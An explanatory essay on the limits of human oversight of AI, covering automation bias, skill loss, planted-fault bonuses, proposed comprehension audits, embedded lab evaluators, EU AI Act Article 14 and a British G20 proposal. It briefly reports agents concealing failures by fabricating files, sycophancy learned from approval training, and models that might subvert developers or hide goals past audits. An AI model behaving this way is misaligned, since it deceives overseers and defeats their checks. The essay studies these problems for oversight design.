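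People do not work only for money, so the formula exaggerates what a conscientious reviewer would demand. But some experimental evidence supports the idea. *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post by Collins (2024), quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. According to the account, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that rewards designed to encourage independent judgement improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental effort, and participants completed fewer tasks. Money also has limits. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI's wrong answers even with a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

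### Keeping the skill to judge

An attentive, well-paid reviewer still has to know the work. Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate when people stop using them, and that an operator normally takes over from a machine when something is already wrong. The operator therefore needs more skill than usual despite having practised less. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people understand and remember this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Many automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would not have their skills.

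A study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that even experienced specialists can lose skill. According to The Decoder, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before and some after their clinics began using it routinely. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network). The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the decline, and it involved only one AI system.

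*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how people acquire a skill. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or finished code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

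The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Seven participants who asked only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes. Four who had the AI write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes but scored 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, and they were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, at 24%. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

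The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which do more of the work and require less thought from the user. If they are right, companies that hand routine programming to agents may produce fewer people who can review the agents' code.

### Authority and information

Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give an overseer influence. For example, a stop button may be broken, or an organisation may routinely ignore what the overseer does. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. So an employee who signs off on an AI's work without the power to refuse, or without the information to judge it, is not responsible in this sense, whatever their job title.

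An organisation can also weaken an overseer's intention to oversee well. Suppose a recruitment manager has to hire the best candidates and also check that the AI ranking them is fair. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to interview candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Making overseers explain their decisions can encourage care, but if they have to file a report only when they overrule the AI, they may find it easier to agree. Sterz and colleagues base these points on research from several fields but do not test them together. They also do not say how much power or knowledge an overseer needs in a particular job. Two years later, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) still described the roles in human oversight as unclear and the steps for putting it into practice as opaque.

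Information is a particular problem with AI agents, because much of what an approver knows about an agent's work comes from the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and cases in which agents concealed a failure, for instance by fabricating a file. An approver therefore needs some information that does not pass through the agent, such as the raw log of its actions, which a company can also use to check the agent's summaries.

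Approvers also need to know the circumstances of a command. The same command to send code to a repository may be routine if the repository is private and a serious leak if it is public. After the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it such details about the environment. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. A person who sees only the text of a command lacks the same details.

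### When overseeing weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems reinforce each other, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent do less of the work themselves, so they become less familiar with it and less able to judge it. They then approve plans they have not properly examined. If developers train on those approvals as a sign of success, the system may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even worse.

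The GPT-4o update shows that training on approval can make a model more sycophantic. Mitchell and colleagues present the rest of the loop as a possibility, but they report no experiment that traces the whole loop from tired reviewers to a changed model and back.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that people have to follow and authorise as they happen. Agents are also changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. This reply is reasonable, but much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from self-reports and short studies, so the damage could be smaller than they fear.

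Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but they don't share others' expectation that these will solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and a tired person may not read them closely. They answer the objection that well-aligned systems will not need oversight by pointing out that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences can go wrong if the people giving them stop judging carefully.

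### Planted faults

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. The organisation can respond to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training. This test measures attention more directly than recording how long people spend on each review or how often they disagree with the AI. Those records can reveal a decline in attention, but keeping them is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about them can keep a page open without reading it.

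Planted faults can also solve the payment problem. In the scheme that Yin and colleagues propose, the company plants a fault in a share s of the outputs and pays a bonus b whenever a reviewer corrects one. A careful check is then worthwhile if

b > k/(sc)

The required bonus no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. With the earlier figures and faults in 5% of outputs, it has to exceed $25. The company pays it on only 4% of outputs, so the average cost is about $1 per output, the same as the cost of the reviewer's effort. Reviewers have to supply the right answer to earn the bonus, so they can't earn it by simply rejecting everything.

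Planted cases work only if the company knows the right answer to every one and reviewers cannot tell them from ordinary cases. Yin and colleagues suggest creating them by altering the AI's outputs or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Past mistakes are more realistic, but there may not be enough of them. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Yin and colleagues assume the company tells reviewers how often it plants faults, which should reduce this problem.

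The formula still depends on the catch rate c, which is close to zero if careful reading hardly improves a reviewer's chance of recognising a fault. In that case, no affordable bonus will make the effort worthwhile. The problem is harder to notice when reviewers can recognise the planted faults but not the subtler ones that the system makes on its own. They stay alert, earn their bonuses and pass the test, but miss the system's real faults.

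### Practice and fewer approvals

To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if they cannot. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends similar practice for office workers and compares it to pilots flying without autopilot. Such a rule may be hard to enforce. In an early trial for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next trial despite stricter warnings. Practice also helps little when no person can do the task. A simulator cannot include faults nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses.

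Asking for fewer approvals is probably the easiest remedy to adopt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends asking for decisions at defined points, according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. The gap suggests that users engage with plans, but it doesn't prove that they read them more carefully, since they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

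Organisations can also group too many actions together. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, reviewers left no more comments on longer code changes than on shorter ones. The Singapore document would also let companies relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. But a good record may only mean that reviewers did not recognise the agent's mistakes.

### What still helps when the reviewer cannot recognise a fault

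Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, changes of task, planted faults and audits keep working even when an overseer's judgement has weakened, because they do not depend on that judgement in the moment. This holds when the overseer is tired, but not when the model is more capable than the overseer. Rest, bonuses, practice and fewer approvals bring a reviewer's catch rate closer to that person's best, but a reviewer whose best is 5% will still miss 95% of the faults. Another recommendation, having reviewers record their own opinion before they see the AI's, requires reviewers who can form a useful opinion themselves. It brought no visible benefit in the trial with heart sounds, even though the physicians could do the task.

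Authority and independent information depend less on the reviewer's expertise. Someone who cannot follow an agent's work may still notice that its log contradicts its summary, or that it contacted a server it had no reason to use. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the overseer should not be someone who benefits from approval, which makes it easier for a reviewer to admit uncertainty. An organisation can then accept "I cannot tell" as a verdict and hold back the output until someone finds better evidence. If the system's abilities far exceeded its reviewers', this rule would hold back a great deal of sound work, and the organisation would have to be willing to accept that.

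## Independent audits and legal duties

A company with a rule against releasing work its reviewers cannot judge may fall behind competitors that release theirs, so it has a reason to relax the rule. It may also wrongly believe that its own checks work. Outside auditors and regulators usually gain less from a release, but they can help only if they see enough to recognise a failure and someone has the power to stop the work.

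### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors examine the people responsible for AI-made research as well as the research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would pick a piece of a laboratory's work and question the people responsible for it. If nobody could explain an important part, the laboratory would have to stop developing that part and hold back every release that depends on it. No laboratory has tried this yet.

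Each audit covers one contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model learns. A contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it the AI did.

The auditors need expert knowledge of the field, and they spend their first weeks learning the laboratory's systems. They then follow its code, experiments and release plans, and select contributions to audit within a fixed budget. They pick some at random, so that the results are evidence about the rest, and others because of a warning sign, such as a team merging far more code while its reviewers comment less.

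The contributors do not know about the audit while the auditors prepare. The auditors read the design, code, results and records of decisions, looking for evidence of what people understood when they approved the work. If they find enough evidence, or if little is at stake, they can stop there and write a short report, unless they selected the contribution at random.

Otherwise they call a meeting, with too little notice for anyone to learn the work from scratch. It lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to produce answers, and they must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone can answer questions about each important point.

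The contributors need to understand the design, the code and the research process thoroughly, and to know the results well. They do not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry in general understands.

| Outcome | Typical reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody can answer adequately on every important point | Work continues, perhaps with recommendations |
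| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important part, or an expert has left | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or many gaps in an important part | Development and dependent releases stop, including internal use, until auditors verify the remedy |
| Unable to assess | The meeting did not take place in time | The same restrictions as a failure, until it does |

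The team can ask for corrections to a draft report and appeal the final one. A review board decides the appeal mainly from the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional case, which they drafted with an AI model. A team has built a system that tries out many training settings and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of it, every automated test passed, and a person reviewed every change. The team's leader explains the design well. When the auditor asks about runs that stop early, the leader says the system leaves them out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where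 the code does this, and they find that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first with scores for tests it never completed. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

In another invented case, an engineer gets a strange result, lists three possible causes, repeats the test and submits the report without finding out which cause was responsible. Under questioning, the engineer admits having no good reason for discarding the first run. The team passes, with recommendations, because the audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether they did it well.

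### What changes when people are the sample

In a comprehension audit, the auditor has to judge whether a person's explanation fits the work, which is often much easier than judging whether the work is right, as an ordinary spot check requires. In the first case, a follow-up question and a look at the code were enough, and the auditor did not have to be able to build the system or spot the fault in advance. The auditor therefore has to keep up with the laboratory's engineers, not with its AI, and a stronger model makes the audit harder only if it makes the work harder to explain.

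An auditor can more easily judge whether a team understands its design than whether the design is sound. But a team may understand its design perfectly and still miss a well-hidden backdoor, so an auditor who always recognised a lack of understanding would not necessarily catch faulty work. The audit tests one condition of good oversight, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

The engineers and auditors can also share a mistake that the meeting doesn't reveal. Suppose an AI gives the engineers a plausible but wrong account of some code, and the auditors rely on a similar AI to prepare. The two explanations will match, and only someone who reads or runs the code will find out that both are wrong.

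The prospect of an audit might help even when no audit takes place. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. If engineers react the same way, they will learn more about all their contributions, including those the auditors never select. This effect could be more valuable than finding failures through the audits themselves, but nobody has tested it in an AI laboratory.

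### Cost, cramming and failures that audits miss

In a proposed trial, two auditors would conduct at least 22 audits over about three months. This would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, not counting training the auditors or giving them access. That is about 45 hours of auditing and 7 hours of staff time per contribution. A large laboratory could easily manage this, but if it finished 1,000 contributions in those three months, 22 audits would cover about 2% of them.

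Speed may be a greater difficulty than cost. If an audit takes place after the laboratory has trained a model with a faulty method, the laboratory may have to retrain the model, and the fault may be impossible to detect in the finished model. Auditors can reduce this risk by examining contributions just before a large training run. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

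Small samples also miss rare failures. By the usual sampling formula, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including a failure if a quarter of contributions would fail, but only a 16% chance if one in 100 would. These figures hold only if auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it half the time, the 99% drops to about 90%. The audits are therefore suited to detecting a general loss of understanding, but auditors would have to rely on warning signs to find a single team that has lost track of a dangerous project.

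Contributors might memorise answers. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can count missing documentation as evidence that nobody understood the work at the time. But an agent can write excellent documentation that no person has read. Records of what people asked the agent and what they changed in its plans would be better evidence of understanding.

Auditors may be tempted to let AI do their work. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, recalls a report that OpenAI dismissed several contractors who had used AI to grade its models' answers. Comprehension auditors may use AI to search and learn, but they have to run the meeting and justify the grade from their own understanding. A review board watches for signs of overreliance on AI.

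In the trial, the auditors would grade separately, and Bodkin and colleagues want them to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. This standard could be easy to meet if nearly everyone passes, because two auditors who each gave a pass at random 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of ratings. Measuring agreement also can't detect gaps that both auditors overlook.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with few failures could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit does not detect ignorance. Planted cases could help separate these explanations. For example, a laboratory could ask some volunteers to defend work they had only skimmed, without telling the auditors, and count how many failed.

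The hardest case is work that no human can understand. Taken strictly, the rule would stop such work even if it were correct and valuable. For example, it might block a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though people could rely on the result before they understood the argument. Bodkin and colleagues accept this kind of loss for AI that builds AI, until somebody makes a strong case that the process is safe without human understanding.

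The audits exempt the inner workings of trained models, because no laboratory could pass otherwise. This exemption is reasonable, but a model's hidden goals would be in those inner workings. A laboratory could therefore pass every audit without knowing whether its new model was trying to deceive it.

### Steering by intent and monitoring by exception

Leading laboratories are moving towards an arrangement in which people review only exceptions. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described stages in a company's adoption of AI and placed Anthropic at the third, "pushing toward 4". At the fourth stage, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people set the goals and "monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. "Led" here means that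 Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work, all of which a person can do without understanding the result.

There are good reasons to manage by exception. People cannot read the output of a thousand agents, and in Anthropic's test an automatic classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. If software handles the routine cases, people can spend an hour on a case that needs it.

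But this works only for problems the software flags. In the fictional ranking system, every test passed and every change had a reviewer, so a manager waiting for an exception would have seen nothing unusual. A manager who has not followed the work is also badly prepared when an alarm comes, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants.

The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Bodkin and colleagues see no reason to accept AI review as adequate without evidence. A defender of AI review could reply that nobody has shown human review to be adequate either, and that the available measurements are discouraging. Companies can combine the two, leaving routine checks to software and using comprehension audits to find out whether the people who set the goals could still take over.

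### What outsiders examine and who can stop the work

Comprehension audits would add to several other forms of outside assurance, most of which let an outsider see the work but not stop it.

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audits (proposed) | Whether staff can explain their work | The laboratory's leaders, who promise in advance to stop after a failure |
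| Audit levels for AI companies (proposed) | Safety and security practices, systems and documents | The company, or a regulator that acts on the report |
| Assessors working inside OpenAI | Agreed questions about training, models and monitoring | OpenAI |
| Licences for US reactor operators | What each operator knows and does in an emergency | The operator at the controls, or the regulator |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines the audit levels, which range from level 1, offering limited assurance, to level 4, offering very high assurance. From level 2 upwards, auditors spend months inside a company with deep access to its systems and processes, and they can interview staff about how those processes work in practice. These interviews might reveal that an engineer does not understand a system, but they are not meant to test this. The levels are still far more demanding than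 ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard under which Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates. Auditors for that standard check that a company has suitable management processes, but they do not check whether its staff understand what they build.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work in their companies with employee-like access. Amodei also wanted governments to require it. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research, for instance, is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether the models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement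 learning run and can set its own priorities within that run.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the assessors get only the access that OpenAI considers necessary for each question. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before it can publish something it learned from an employee. Outside readers may therefore learn that a safeguard failed without seeing enough evidence to judge how badly.

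OpenAI and Anthropic both sought control over what auditors publish and defended this as protection for trade secrets, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. A letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had already set out conditions for embedded evaluators, as The News International reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

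The US government has encouraged audits without requiring them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as continued self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee review by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

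Nuclear power is an example of compulsory examinations for people. Anyone who operates the controls of an American power reactor unsupervised must hold a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, partly on a simulator. Licensed operators must keep passing tests throughout their careers, and the commission can suspend or revoke their licences. An operator can shut the reactor down.

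The comparison has limits, because nuclear examiners know the right answers. A reactor follows well-understood physics, so examiners can simulate a fault and check whether the operator responds correctly. Bodkin and colleagues note that an AI system's behaviour emerges from training and that even its designers cannot read it from the code. AI companies could still adopt the principle that people prove their competence before they take control, instead of after something has gone wrong.

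### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Under Article 14, the provider of such a system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

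Suppose an employer uses a system that ranks job applicants. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the person who oversees it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the danger of automation bias;
- interpret the rankings correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse a ranking;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

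A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 also obliges the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. McClune complains that nobody specifies who these people are or how companies should comply. The Act does describe the qualities these people need, but it requires no examination like the one reactor operators take, so employers largely decide for themselves who is competent.

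Article 14 directly addresses two of the conditions for effective oversight by requiring that overseers have knowledge and the power to intervene. It does less about attention and motives. Telling people about automation bias does not remove it, and an overseer with a quota of applications to process may have no time to question the rankings. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could override every recommendation, yet their accuracy fell as the AI got worse. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not expressly require anyone to measure the actual rate.

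Under the Act, national authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and a provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

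The Act also leaves out most of the work that comprehension audits would examine. It does not apply to research and development on an AI system before its release, and its list of high-risk uses does not include writing code for an AI laboratory.

### When a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued before the Act became law that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. The presence of a human then gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the assumption that someone will correct its mistakes. If the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the developer can blame the person who was supposed to prevent the harm.

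In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, although the company kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and relied on judges to weigh the score alongside other evidence. These safeguards can be reassuring, but they don't protect the defendant if a judge gives the score too much weight.

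Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This moves the main decision from an individual reviewer to an institution, and to a time before anyone has been harmed.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that human oversight is meant to supplement a sound system, not replace one. The Act has separate requirements, such as those for risk management, data and accuracy, and oversight addresses the risks that remain. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human review can also improve results when the reviewer is better at the task than the system, but this reply is weakest when the system is far more capable than the reviewer.

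The danger of blaming the reviewer also applies to comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues mention Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", for a person who takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control. In Bodkin and colleagues' design, the whole team is responsible, an executive has to remedy a failure, and the laboratory may not punish anyone for a poor answer. They also limit the questions to things the contributors could reasonably know. These protections are sensible, but coworkers will still know whose answers stopped a release, and a rule against retaliation can't entirely prevent the consequences.

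Green's demand for evidence is compatible with human oversight. A company could satisfy much of it by testing its reviewers on known faults and publishing their catch rate and false alarm rate. If the catch rate were very low, the company could no longer cite its reviewers as a reason to trust the system.

### The British proposal

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI. The previous day, the government's AI Security Institute had warned in a letter that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails":

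- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham added that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked whether companies would agree to this, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that the proposal came partly from conversations with the companies, some of which now wanted governments to intervene.

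Being able to tell when AI is going wrong is the most demanding of these aims. Governments can require companies to report incidents and admit inspectors, but they cannot make a reviewer recognise a fault beyond human judgement. The proposal does not yet explain how governments would meet this aim. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detail on possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute described its work as a contribution to best practice and stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

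The compact is so far a proposal with no legal force. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and wants common international principles before a British AI bill, which has no timetable. Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to begin sooner.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. In November, Byrne's committee identified further gaps in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of a power to stop. An international agreement would take longer and depend on more governments. Chatham House's *How the UK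 should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs the United States and China to take part.
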